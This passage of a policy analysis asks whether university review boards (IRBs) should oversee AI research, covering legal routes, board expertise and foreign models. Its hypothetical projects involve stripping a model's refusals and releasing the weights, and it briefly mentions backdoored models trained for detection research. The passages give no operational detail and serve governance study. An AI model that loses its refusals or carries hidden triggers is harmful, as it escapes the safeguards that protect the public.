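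Boards in the survey relied most often on the sponsor's brochure about the drug, which 73% used to a great extent. Nearly all the chairs also took some reassurance from the FDA's clearance of a drug for testing. A board reviewing Project B would have the laboratory's description of its own model but no comparable clearance from a regulator.

Boards look less capable when observed directly. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 boards at large medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. When a study carried more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not discuss ways to reduce it. Project B has no participants and therefore no consent form, so a board would be left to weigh risks against benefits and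 look for ways to reduce the risks, the tasks that the observed boards most often skipped.

Different boards also treat the same study differently. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed one study of quality improvement through 14 IRBs. Twelve approved it by the quicker expedited route and two took it to a full meeting. Eleven sites required documented consent and the others did not. England's Health Research Authority, which coordinates 67 research ethics committees, checks for inconsistency by giving several of them the same project and comparing their minutes. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) used this exercise to develop a consistency score.

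Some of this variation is harmless. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* argues that small committees facing hard ethical problems will naturally have some disagreements, and most of the disagreement in Patel's case was over procedure. Variation could matter more for a dangerous model. If one university required a laboratory to keep its weights private and another allowed their release, the first university's restriction would not stop a criminal from using the second's copy.

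Nobody has good evidence on whether boards protect even the people they are meant to protect. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted about 2,300 IRBs in the United States. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the health department inspects few of them, and one of its agencies aims for three or four routine inspections a year. GAO also found that the Office for Human Research Protections and the Food and Drug Administration had not assessed how effective boards are, which the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* cites as a reason for new research. A proper test would be hard to run because some participants would have to take part in research that no board had reviewed. The lack of evidence doesn't show that boards fail, but it weakens any argument for expanding the system based on its record.

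### What happens when boards meet AI

The evidence on boards' expertise in AI comes mostly from reports and discussions rather than from tests of their decisions. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) found 38 relevant studies from around the world. Only a minority suggested that boards generally lacked the range of expertise their work required. Concerns about specialised areas, including data science and cutting-edge technology, were much more common. The search dates from February 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so boards may have gained expertise since.

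The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded in a report the same year that many committees lacked the resources, expertise and training to deal with the risks of AI, and that traditional research ethics assumes a closer relationship between researcher and subject than most AI work involves. Waeiss and colleagues say that only US rules stop ethics committees from considering downstream consequences. If so, the report's findings about committees elsewhere suggest that repealing the long-range effects clause would leave much of the problem unsolved. In interviews for *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, staff of Tanzanian committees likewise reported that their training covered clinical trials and offered little on AI.

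Committees have also approved AI research that later caused an outcry. Times Higher Education cited examples from the Ada Lovelace report, including facial recognition systems said to identify gay people or criminals and chatbots that can spread disinformation. Approval doesn't prove that the committees misunderstood the technology, since they may have understood it and considered its wider effects outside their remit.

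At OHRP's 2024 workshop, the moderator, Jessica Vitak, said that IRBs are not well prepared to understand or prevent the harms that AI projects can do. Iris Jenkins of Virginia Tech thought boards probably disagree even about whether training an algorithm on identifiable records that are de-identified first involves human subjects. Eric Mah, a research administrator at the University of California, San Diego, said the IRB system was not designed to solve problems that the AI community had not solved. A member of the public complained that investigators can "push people around" with technical vocabulary. These were opinions at a meeting, and most of the speakers had medical research in mind. Still, they came from people who run or advise the system, and none described boards as ready to take on AI alone.

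Better tools may help boards review AI studies. Eto's *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool* offers them prompts sorted by type of risk and stage of development. The developers report testing it at more than 23 institutions, with a 21% improvement in reviewers' confidence, though reviewers can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

The tool also covers only human subjects research. It draws on four of the seven kinds of AI risk on MIT's list: discrimination and toxic output, privacy and security, misinformation, and the way people interact with AI. It leaves out the list's category for misuse by malicious actors. Its three stages run from early exploration, which it rates as lower risk because few participants are involved, to real-world use, which it rates as higher. That order makes sense for a diagnostic program that can hurt nobody until a doctor relies on it, but it is wrong for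 a jailbroken model, because the dangerous weights exist as soon as the student finishes training, with no participants at all.

### Consultants, training and specialist panels

One reply to the expertise objection is that boards can consult outside experts. Silverman's advice to boards at the OHRP workshop was "Never worry alone". Tumilty and colleagues reviewed studies that found outside experts helpful when boards used them, but they also found that little is known about how often boards do so. Only 8.2% of the chairs surveyed by Baugh and colleagues said their boards relied on outside experts to a great extent for early trials. Among chairs whose boards reviewed neurological studies, 72% said their boards rarely sought outside help with them, though many of those boards had a member who knew neurology and may not have needed help. A board with no machine learning expertise has more reason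 to consult an expert, but it may also be less able to tell when a project needs one.

Finding the consultant could also be difficult. At a small university, the only people who can judge a jailbroken model may work in the laboratory that wants to build it, or in a neighbouring one, so they would hardly be independent. Universities could share reviewers, and several studies in the scoping review recommended more collaboration between boards.

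Training has a more modest use. The Ada Lovelace Institute and its partners wrote six mock AI research proposals, and an expert workshop found such case studies useful for teaching people to recognise common problems. A board member who had worked through a case like Project B would at least know to ask where the weights will be stored. Reid Blackman, an ethics consultant at the OHRP workshop, thought IRBs mainly need to know how to ask the right questions, such as whether the team has checked for a particular fault and can prove it, though someone still has to judge the answers. Mah complained that much existing ethics training is meaningless because people click through it.

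A university could instead give model projects to a specialist panel, within the IRB or separate from it. This would largely meet the expertise objection, provided the university could find and pay the members. It would also remove much of the reason to use the IRB, because new people would be doing the useful work. Waeiss and colleagues are wary of creating new regulatory bodies, which they say can communicate poorly and apply rules unevenly, and they prefer a process in which other academics coach researchers. They are not neutral, since Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* reports that Margaret Levi, one of the four, helped propose Stanford's version of that process.

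### Delay and workload

Review takes time, and some of the delayed projects would be attempts to make AI safer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes how researchers have trained models with hidden "backdoors" that cause harmful behaviour only on a specific trigger, then tested whether safety methods can detect this behaviour. People outside AI companies can use such models to audit the companies' methods. The document cites a survey that found too little research of this kind. If universities needed approval for it and companies did not, outside auditing would probably become even scarcer.

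In Patel's study, approval took an average of 14 days, but researchers had already spent an average of 45 days getting their applications in. Two months is tolerable for a three-year project but a long wait for a student who wants to repeat a published jailbreak on a newly released model, especially if anyone else can download a jailbroken copy in the meantime. The forum post about protecting AI systems, whose writer is sympathetic to IRB-like rules, also warns against immediately adding a lot of red tape to safety research.

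The number of projects a board would review depends on what triggers a review. *Whose Safety?* (2026) surveyed 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 21.4%, or about 467 papers from laboratories worldwide, designed attacks on models. Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together accounted for only 28 papers. These counts give only a rough idea of the workload, because they sort papers by topic rather than by how dangerous the models are, and they leave out unpublished work. Even so, a rule aimed at the most hazardous projects looks manageable, while a rule like Marymount's, which covers everything that uses machine learning, would overwhelm the board of a large research university with harmless projects.

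Boards have a history of taking on extra work. *Regulating Creativity* (2007) describes how IRB control spread from medicine to much of social science and even some of the humanities. The AAUP, an association of US professors, has recorded biomedical researchers' complaints that the system uses scarce resources on minimal-risk studies and imposes a heavy administrative burden. *Science Is the Thing* (2025) called for restoring the balance between boards and investigators. At the OHRP workshop, Mah warned of "mission creep" for boards that are already overburdened. Reviewing Project B would leave a board less time for drug trials, where its role is clear and specific people are at risk.

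### Politics and false reassurance

With a wider mandate, boards would also have to decide what the world is better off not knowing. The drafters of the Common Rule seem to have wanted to keep them away from such questions, and *Research and Reasons* (2025), one of the commentaries on Chapman's article, defends the clause that does so. Boards would find these questions difficult in AI research, because one member might think advanced AI could kill everyone while another thinks the fear is marketing. The two could agree on every technical fact in a protocol and still vote differently.

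Sahoo and colleagues suggest limiting their proposed veto to the transfer and deployment of research, so that it would not cover inquiry or publication. In Project A, a reviewer could then stop the student from posting the weights but could not forbid the experiment or the paper about it. This would answer most of the academic-freedom objection, since other scientists could still learn that refusals are easy to remove. They would find the result harder to check without the model, although the reviewer could let them use it under supervision. But the student would already have built the model, so the limited veto would do nothing about theft unless the university also set rules for storing the model.

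Approval can also make people less careful. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* warns that impact statements may give researchers and readers a false sense of security if they omit some risks. Waeiss and colleagues think the focus on IRBs may already encourage investigators to hand over responsibility for the ethics of their work. A conference committee considering Encore, the censorship-measurement project, gave weight to responses from boards that had only said they had no jurisdiction. A formal approval would mislead people more easily. If a board without the right expertise approved Project A after carefully discussing the raters' consent form, an editor who saw "IRB approved" could reasonably assume that someone had also checked whether the weights were safe to release.

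## The legal routes by which a board's mandate could be widened

A university does not need federal permission to have its IRB review Projects A and B. Marymount University already sends all its machine learning research to its board under its own policy. Requiring this review at every laboratory with a federal grant is harder, because OHRP, the agencies that share the Common Rule, or Congress would have to act.

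### University policy

The Common Rule sets a minimum, which a university can exceed. The university employs the researchers, enrols the students, runs the servers and receives the grants, so it can require IRB approval for work that involves any of them. It could require approval for all machine learning, as Marymount does, or only for projects that remove refusals from models above some level of capability.

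Until recently, a university could also extend the federal rule to all its non-exempt human subjects research, whoever paid for it. It did this by "checking the box" on the assurance form that universities file with OHRP. Kelly (2024), who was a compliance analyst at OHRP, explains in *The Implications of “checking the box” on Your Federalwide Assurance* that this allowed OHRP to investigate studies that had no money from the health department.

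When the agencies revised the Common Rule in 2017, they announced that OHRP would remove this option. But the option had never been part of the regulation, so the new rule did not abolish it. Kelly reports that universities were often surprised to learn that OHRP still had authority over studies without HHS funding. OHRP did not remove the option until March 2026. The current assurance, OHRP's *FWA Form to 2029*, applies only to research that a Common Rule agency conducts or supports.

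Checking the box would never have brought Project B before a board. It made the source of funding irrelevant, but the research still had to involve human subjects.

According to OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement*, a university may continue to apply the Common Rule to all its research under its own policy, but OHRP will not oversee studies that only the policy covers. The same would be true of a university policy that extended board review to models. If a board carelessly approved a dangerous project, or the university quietly stopped sending it such projects, OHRP would have no authority to investigate.

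State law complicates this in some places. A commenter on the new form said that removing the box affects which studies fall under human subjects rules in states such as Virginia. OHRP replied that its action did not directly change state law, and that it had delayed the removal to give universities time to work with their legislatures.

Section 46.112 of the Common Rule (*Review by Institution* in the Code of Federal Regulations) lets university officials refuse research that the IRB has approved, but bars them from approving research that it has rejected. The section is limited to research "covered by this policy", so it applies to the study of Project A's raters but not to Project B. The university can still stop Project B by refusing the use of its servers. But if a board acting under university policy rejects the project, a vice president who wants the grant can overrule it unless the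 policy forbids this. A university that wants its board to be independent on model projects therefore has to write that into the policy.

It also has to write the criteria. Applying the Common Rule to model projects would accomplish almost nothing, because its approval criteria concern risks to subjects and Project B has no subjects. A workable policy would have the board consider what the model can do, how the laboratory will store it and who will get a copy, and let the board refuse a project or set conditions on those grounds.

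When a study has both raters and a hazardous model, the board should record which of its conditions come from the federal rule and which from the university. Otherwise a researcher could reasonably complain that the board had refused a federally covered study for a reason it should disregard under the federal rule.

A later administration could repeal such a policy as easily as an earlier one adopted it, and professors who dislike it will press for repeal. The policy also applies only at the university that adopts it, so if the student in Project A has a co-author at another university, the co-author can do the fine-tuning there.

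### OHRP guidance

OHRP can issue guidance on the Common Rule without amending it, and could use that guidance to settle several questions that boards now have to answer for themselves. It could explain when a model that has memorised personal details contains identifiable private information. It could say that posting weights is not "applying knowledge", which would allow boards to consider the release. It could also say that a theft of weights during an approved study is an unanticipated problem involving risks to others, or endorse SACHRP's advice on non-subjects.

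Most of this would help only once a study is before a board. Project B would stay outside the board's jurisdiction because a model is not a living individual, and guidance can't change that. The people a model could hurt are living individuals, as OHRP might argue, but the laboratory has obtained no information about them. If OHRP announced that Project B involved human subjects anyway, it would contradict the definition it was interpreting. The Supreme Court held in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that courts should defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only where the text is genuinely ambiguous, and it is hard to find that ambiguity here.

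The heads of the Common Rule agencies have more discretion than OHRP in borderline cases. They make the final judgment on whether the rule covers an activity, and that judgment must be consistent with the Belmont Report's principles. An agency head could reasonably decide that emailing flawed code to unsuspecting Linux maintainers is human subjects research. The same decision would be much harder to justify for a project whose only data is model outputs.

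OHRP's guidance also applies to fewer laboratories than the rule does. Molly Klote, who directed OHRP in 2025 after working at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), said in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) that the VA, unlike the agencies inside HHS, does not have to follow OHRP's guidance. The National Science Foundation, which funds much academic computer science, is also outside HHS and presumably does not have to follow it either. If OHRP published guidance on model weights, many of the laboratories that make them would therefore have a funder free to read the rule differently.

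OHRP issues guidance fairly quickly. In November 2009 it released drafts on continuing review and conditional approval for comment, and it finished both a year later. Another draft, on people who leave a study early, took from December 2008 to September 2010.

### OHRP after the cuts

OHRP had more staff on those dates. *Outrage of the Month* (Steinbrook, 2025) reports that the office had about 10 employees in the spring of 2025, compared with about 40 at full strength. Steinbrook works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposed the cuts, but other accounts agree on the size of the office. Klote's dismissal as director took effect on July 18, 2025, and her deputy took early retirement. Puresource News later reported that OHRP still had 10 employees and had gone about a year without directors for policy, compliance or education. An HHS spokeswoman replied that the office "remains fully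 engaged and capable" of doing its work.

OHRP still carries out routine tasks, but there is less sign of new policy. In spring 2026, HHS announced that the new assurance form was running and that three of the office's existing courses were available on a public health training network. As of May 2026, however, HHS listed no open consultations on OHRP guidance, and the latest draft, from January 2025, was about tissue biopsies in clinical trials.

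The office was already stretched before the cuts. In 2021 it began investigating a suicide in a study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute and found wider failures in how the institute's board reviewed research. The head of the office's compliance division recalled that this investigation took up perhaps 60–70% of the division's time, according to an extract that the Center for Genetics and Society republished. Whatever its guidance said, the office could not also have policed thousands of model projects.

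OHRP also lost its main source of outside advice when HHS terminated SACHRP, effective March 31, 2025. Bourque and Hesse (2025) pointed out in *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* that the committee's members were volunteers, so ending it would save the government very little. SACHRP had written the most detailed official advice on both AI and non-subjects, and its papers are still available to boards. Former members have since formed an independent committee that can continue to publish opinions, but these will have less authority than advice requested by the health secretary.

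When Klote left, OHRP lost an online tool that would have been useful for model research, because nobody else was there to continue the work. She had developed the tool at the VA, and OHRP was adapting it for HHS-funded studies. It takes a researcher through branching questions to determine whether a project is research and where it should go for approval. A national version could have given Projects A and B the same answer at every university, and somebody could later have added a question about hazardous weights.

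Klote wanted to deregulate, so even a fully staffed OHRP was not about to widen the boards' mandate. Her plans included a new exemption for research on how hospitals adopt better treatments, and she wanted evidence on whether several of the 2018 requirements worked.

### What one agency can do alone

An agency that wanted an IRB to review Project B might not have to amend the Common Rule. Section 46.101(d) of HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) allows the head of an agency to require research that it conducts, supports or regulates "but not otherwise covered by this policy" to comply with some or all of the policy. Read literally, the provision extends beyond human subjects research and would let the director of the National Science Foundation require IRB review for every grant that produces a jailbroken model.

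The words "not otherwise covered" must refer to something, and research with no human subjects most obviously falls outside the policy. A university might still object that a policy for protecting human subjects can't sensibly extend to research without any, and the policy's title would support that argument.

The larger difficulty is that a board reviewing Project B under the Common Rule's approval criteria would have nothing to weigh, just as it would under a badly drafted university policy. The agency would therefore have to add its own terms to the grant, such as limits on who may hold the weights. It might then question the need for an IRB, since it could enforce those terms itself or name another reviewer.

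Agencies can also waive parts of the rule. Klote told Defino that they could do so for randomised trials of different ways to protect participants, and then write new rules based on the results. She had in mind requirements such as a summary of key information in consent forms. An agency could test the long-range effects clause the same way, by waiving it for half the boards in a group, giving all of them the same AI studies with human participants, and comparing their decisions. This would show whether boards without the clause catch real hazards or mostly argue about politics. A waiver would still not affect Project B, because an agency can only waive requirements that already apply.

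### Amending the Common Rule

Repealing the long-range effects clause would be the smallest useful amendment. If the student in Project A was studying the raters, the board could then consider what strangers might do with the released weights without arguing that this is not an effect of "applying knowledge". But under the remaining text, boards would still weigh benefits against risks to subjects. To require boards to consider other people, the agencies would also have to add words such as "and others" to the criteria.

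Bringing Project B within the board's mandate would require changing what the rule covers. It would make more sense to create a separate category of research, with its own criteria and no consent requirement, than to redefine "human subject" to include anyone whom the research foreseeably endangers. That redefinition would cause trouble throughout the regulation. The student in Project A would need consent from everyone who might one day lose money to a fraud committed using the weights, and nobody knows who those people are. The board could waive consent only if it found that the risk to them was minimal, and the reason for reviewing the project would be that it might not be.

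Either amendment would need many agencies to agree, because each has adopted the Common Rule separately, in much the same words. The foreign-aid agency's regulations, for instance, repeat the section on officials' power to refuse research (eCFR, *Review by Institution*). To join, AmeriCorps, the national service agency, had to propose its own rule in 2022, as part 2558 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. If HHS alone dropped the long-range effects clause, a board would have to apply the clause to a study with defence funding but ignore it if the same study had health funding. A smaller split of this kind already exists, because the Justice Department still uses the pre-2018 text.

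The last full revision is the best guide to how long agreement takes. HHS published its first notice in 2011, and PRIM&R's *DHHS Releases Long-awaited Proposed Changes to the Common Rule* noted that the proposed rule came four years later. HHS and 15 other departments and agencies issued that proposal on September 8, 2015, and the final rule on January 19, 2017, according to the Federal Register. Because of several delays, universities did not have to comply until 2019, more than seven years after the first notice. A revision that started in January 2027 and moved at the same pace would take effect in 2034.

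Two of the main changes in the 2015 proposal, as HHS summarised it, would have widened the rule. One would have covered every clinical trial at a university that received federal money for human subjects research, whoever paid for the trial. The other would generally have required consent for research on stored blood and tissue, even if the researcher could not tell whose it was. The agencies adopted neither, though they did keep new exemptions for low-risk research and end yearly reviews for many studies. Both rejected changes would have protected identifiable groups of patients and donors, which is what boards were set up to do. Extending the rule to research with no participants would be a much bigger change.

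HHS is now planning another revision, which is heading towards less review. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the Common Rule among its deregulatory actions. The department is "considering revising" the rule to reduce burden and ambiguity, for example through clearer terminology, more exemptions for low-risk research and easier handling of very small changes to protocols. The listing does not mention AI or people outside a study. As of September 2026, the proposal had not appeared. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, strongly criticises the plan but quotes the official agenda entry, which promises "a more risk-based application" of the protections and more attention to high-risk activities.

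Somebody who wants boards to review dangerous models could use those phrases in a public comment, arguing that a rule that excuses harmless surveys to concentrate on serious hazards might also cover a few serious hazards it now misses. The comment would probably fail, because the agenda entry is about risks to participants and the department aims to give boards less to do. But the consultation would be the first formal chance in a decade to put the argument to the agencies, and submitting a comment is free.

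A wider rule would also have to survive in court. The statute behind the HHS rule, section 491(a) of the Public Health Service Act, directs the secretary to require review boards for "research involving human subjects" in order to protect the subjects' rights. A university forced to submit Project B could argue that HHS had gone beyond the statute. HHS would probably answer that it may set conditions on its own grants. But in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, so HHS could not count on a court accepting its interpretation merely because it was reasonable.

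### A new statute

Congress could remove that doubt by extending section 491(a) to research that creates a specified hazard, or by writing a separate law. It could also go further than any agency by covering work that no agency funds, including company work. This would answer one of the better objections to a rule for universities alone, which is that a student who can't build a jailbroken model on campus can take a job at a company and build it there.

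Passing a law is harder than amending a regulation, but it isn't always slower. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study. If a model from a university laboratory caused a disaster, Congress might act just as fast. But the law would probably focus on that disaster, as the 1974 act focused on the abuse of research subjects, and legislators in a hurry might assign the oversight to IRBs because those are the research oversight bodies they have heard of.

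A statute would also leave agencies to write the rules, which is most of the work. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress told HHS to reconcile the Common Rule with the FDA's separate rules on human subjects as far as possible. The FDA proposed a rule to do so in September 2022 but, according to the Congressional Research Service, had not finalised it by April 2026, more than nine years after the law passed. That task mostly involved matching two existing texts. Deciding which models are hazardous enough to need approval would be harder, and the answer would go out of date much sooner.

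State legislatures could also widen a board's mandate. Kelly notes that some states already have laws on research that the Common Rule does not cover. A state could require its public universities, or everyone within its borders, to get approval before building certain models. Such a law would be easier to pass than a federal one, but a laboratory could avoid it by working with a partner in another state.

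### Free speech and academic freedom

Some legal scholars think that even the present system is unconstitutional. Philip Hamburger has argued for two decades that IRBs amount to licensing, and that the First Amendment was meant to end the practice of making people get official permission before they speak or print. In his view, a committee that must approve research in advance is a censor, because much research consists of asking questions, reading and publishing. The argument is stronger for a historian who wants to interview adults than for a surgeon who wants to try a new operation, because the operation would need controls even if nobody ever wrote about it.

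Project A falls between the two. Fine-tuning a model is an operation on a file, and the government regulates many technical activities without censoring anyone. Writing a paper on how easily a model's refusals can be removed is plainly speech. Posting the weights is harder to classify. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The student could argue the same for weights, since other scientists need them to check the result. But programmers can learn from reading source code, while nobody learns much from reading billions of numbers, so the government could argue that weights are closer to a working machine than to a description of one. The *Junger* court also acknowledged that code performs functions and that the government may have good reasons to regulate them.

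The First Amendment restrains the government, so a private university can require review of any model without violating the amendment, although its professors' contracts may promise academic freedom. A public university is part of the government, so its review requirements must comply with the First Amendment.

A federal agency can more easily defend conditions on its own grants than an attempt to control everything a grant recipient does. The Supreme Court drew roughly this distinction in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), which struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use it to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. A rule that Project A's grant may not pay for releasing the weights therefore looks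 defensible, but a rule that any university with a federal grant must clear all its model research, including privately funded work, would be easier to attack.

Conditions on publication are legally risky for the government, even in a project it funds. In 1991 a federal judge ruled for Stanford University after the National Institutes of Health insisted on approving any publication of preliminary results from a research contract on an artificial heart. The judge found the condition too vague and too broad. A board that could hold back Project A's paper because its findings might help criminals would face the same objection.

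If a law did give boards power over publication, it would probably need safeguards that the Common Rule lacks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve films before anyone could show them. It said that such a board must decide quickly and must itself go to court to block a film, and that the court must also rule promptly. An IRB has no federal deadline, and a researcher whose study it refuses has a right to respond but cannot appeal to anyone else under the Common Rule. Those procedures may be acceptable when the board is protecting participants from an unsafe procedure, but they would be much less acceptable if it were keeping a paper from the public.

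The safest mandate would therefore cover how a laboratory stores a hazardous model and who can copy it, without restricting the paper about it. It would also define the hazard by what the model can do, because a rule against "harmful findings" could lead a court to ask who decides which findings are harmful.

### China's ethics review measures

In China, by contrast, research on a model can need an ethics committee's approval because of what the model might do, even if the research has no human participants. The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), which ten government bodies issued in 2023 and which took effect that December, cover research on people and laboratory animals. They also cover work that directly involves neither but may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

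Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that work on ethically sensitive subjects in fields such as AI must set up their own ethics committee of at least seven people, including experts in the relevant science and in ethics or law. Activities on a national list need both the committee's approval and a review by a second group of outside experts. The list includes algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes, and highly autonomous decision systems for uses that pose risks to safety or health.

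If Project A took place in Beijing, the university could hardly dismiss it just because it studies no people. Officials would have to ask whether a jailbroken model threatens public order or health, which would depend on the model's capabilities. Project B might well need less attention, since steering customers towards one brand of shampoo is very different from mobilising public opinion. In August 2025 China's industry ministry published a draft of separate ethics measures for AI, which also applied based on the risks of the research, whether or not it involved human participants.

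The national list also illustrates what Hamburger and others fear. China's government worries about public opinion and has put models that influence it among the technologies needing the most scrutiny. A researcher studying political persuasion there must satisfy two sets of reviewers. Another country could copy the trigger without the list. But once a committee's jurisdiction depends on harm to society, somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and in China the state decides. It is also hard to tell from the measures how strictly committees apply them, so they are better evidence that a wider mandate is legally possible than that it works.

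### Ethics appraisal in the European Union

The European Union gets some of the same reach through its research funding. Under the 2021 regulation for Horizon Europe, its main research programme, applicants must submit a self-assessment of the foreseeable ethical issues in their project, including those related to its "likely impact". The European Commission screens the proposals with outside ethics experts and sends complex or serious cases for a fuller assessment. The experts can ask for changes, which may become obligations in the grant agreement, and the Commission can reject or end a project that is ethically unacceptable.

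Under the AI section of the Commission's 2021 guidance on the self-assessment, applicants must say whether they will develop, deploy or use AI, and consider matters such as discrimination and harm to society. In another section, they must say whether someone could misuse the results. Both sections apply even without human participants, so the laboratory in Project B would have to describe its model and explain how it will prevent misuse, and an expert could recommend keeping the weights private. An American agency could do something similar through its own grant terms. At least at the start, the quality of the review depends on the laboratory's answers, because the experts work from what applicants tell them.

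A project without EU money does not go through this appraisal, and other European rules fill only part of the gap. The EU's AI Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026) describes two newer documents. The first is a set of non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research, which a European forum updated in May 2026. They cover matters such as disclosing the use of AI and keeping it out of peer review, and are addressed to researchers, institutions and funders, but not ethics committees. The second is a set of draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which treat ethics committee review as one sign that a project is genuine scientific research, but they apply to personal data. If Project B had only private money and used only synthetic text, a laboratory in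 the EU could probably build it with no more outside review than one in Ohio, unless its own country or university required more.

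## Sending the project to a different reviewer: Stanford's ethics panel and the biosafety model

If an IRB finds no human subjects in Project A or Project B, it has nothing more to decide, but the university can still ask another group to review the model. Stanford has used a faculty panel that considers a project's effects on society before the researchers get their grant. Universities that do genetic engineering with National Institutes of Health (NIH) support must have a biosafety committee, which reviews hazardous material whether or not anyone is studying people.

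### How Stanford's panel works

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review had been running for about a year when its founders described it in *ESR* (2021). Stanford's IRBs exclude research on algorithms, so the founders wanted another point at which the university could require a review. They chose funding because researchers seek it so often. A Stanford institute that awards AI grants agreed not to release the money until the panel had finished reviewing a project.

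Applicants send a statement, usually a page or more, with their proposal. In the first part, they describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They are instructed to consider what happens when "someone else builds on your work". An IRB can't refuse Project A over the answer to that question, but in this statement the student would have to answer it, perhaps by promising to keep the weights on a laboratory server. In the second part, applicants set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce the risks, and explain how their own design follows them. The founders added this requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

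The institute judges the proposals on scientific merit and sends the ethics panel only the ones it wants to fund. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a field close to the project and one from a more distant field. They write comments and score their level of concern from 1 to 5, but the applicants never see the score. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying projects. Its members have come from departments including computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology.

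Some applicants get the comments along with the news that the panel will recommend funding, while others have to reply to the comments first. The chairs pass the replies to the professors who raised the concerns, then write back to the applicants or meet them until the plan for reducing the risks seems good enough. The panel can recommend against a grant as a last resort, but the institute kept the final decision and could fund a project that the panel opposed.

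One of the early cases resembles Project A. A team wanted to build models that interpret satellite and similar images for environmental work, and acknowledged in its statement that authoritarian governments might use them for surveillance. The team argued that its models added little risk because such governments could already collect the data they needed, and it promised to work only on environmental uses. The panelists objected that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, and that the team was assuming bad actors would prefer other people's data. They still recommended the grant without asking the team to respond.

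The student in Project A could likewise argue that thousands of abliterated models are already online. That would be a good argument if the base model were old and weak but a bad one if it were much more capable, so someone on the panel would have to be able to tell which it was. *ESR* lists AI and robotics among the panelists' interests, but not computer security.

### What the first year showed

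The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It sent all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%) back to the researchers at least once, and three of the seed proposals more than once. It eventually supported all 41.

The founders then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and received replies from 23 of the 35 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, including 67% of those whom the panel had asked to revise. All respondents were willing to go through the process again, but 37% of those who had not had to revise would do so only if the funder required it.

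These answers are good evidence that researchers found the process bearable but weak evidence that it made the research safer. Bearability matters for any review a university might impose on people who don't legally need one. However, the respondents had all won grants from the institute and might want more, and the people surveying them had designed the process. Some respondents had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The survey also left out the six large grants, which had the most intensive exchanges with the panel. If the process influenced none of the 12 seed projects that did not reply, the share influenced would fall to roughly 40% of all 35.

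"Influenced" could also mean very little. In interviews with researchers from 15 of the projects, only four people could name a concrete change they had made. One of them was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy, which is a large effect for a one-page form. Six others were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the process to keep shaping the work, and five said it had not changed their design. In the survey, 73% agreed that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, but that benefits the researchers and not necessarily anyone else.

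The documents are more convincing evidence than the opinions. The founders compared the applicants' statements with the panel's comments and found that, in 26 of the 35 seed projects, panelists had raised a risk the applicants had missed. Ten of the statements and eight of the panel's responses mentioned misuse of the technology by other people. A panel like this would therefore probably ask about misuse of Project A's model, even if it then accepted a modest promise.

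Most respondents also thought the panel should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal. One engineer, worried about research on dangerous outcomes, said that ethical concerns about a result can make it more important to study. The case for Projects A and B is similar, since both laboratories are building a bad model to learn how to detect or prevent one. A medical researcher doubted that the panel should have much authority unless it also took the blame when an approved project went wrong. At least one panel member had wanted to veto several projects.

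### Projects that never ask for the money

The Stanford panel reviews a project only if the researchers apply to a participating fund. Projects A and B already have federal grants, so the panel would review neither unless the laboratory also wanted the institute's money. The founders answer the charge that the process threatens academic freedom by noting that researchers who dislike the panel's advice can get funding elsewhere, but researchers with hazardous projects can do the same.

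The gap is wider for model research than for most science because a small project may not need a grant. The Stuttgart team produced badly misaligned models with 800 trivia questions. A student with an open-weight model and some time on a shared cluster could do something similar without applying for funding. A university could try to catch such work by attaching the same kind of review to its computing cluster and requiring a short statement before anyone uses it to remove a model's refusals or train in a harmful trait, though this would miss work done on rented cloud machines.

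The process is also mostly a single check at the start. The founders were arranging for researchers to report changes once a year with their grant reports. That would help if the student in Project A switched to a stronger base model in the second year, but not much if the student switched in February and posted the weights in March, before the next report.

In 2021 the founders were talking to funders in other fields, including bioengineering and election research, and hoped that other universities would copy them. They suggested that staff or junior researchers sort the proposals first, which might halve the number that professors had to read. Two of the founders, Waeiss and Levi, still recommended this kind of coaching by colleagues in 2025.

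### Where biosafety committees get their power

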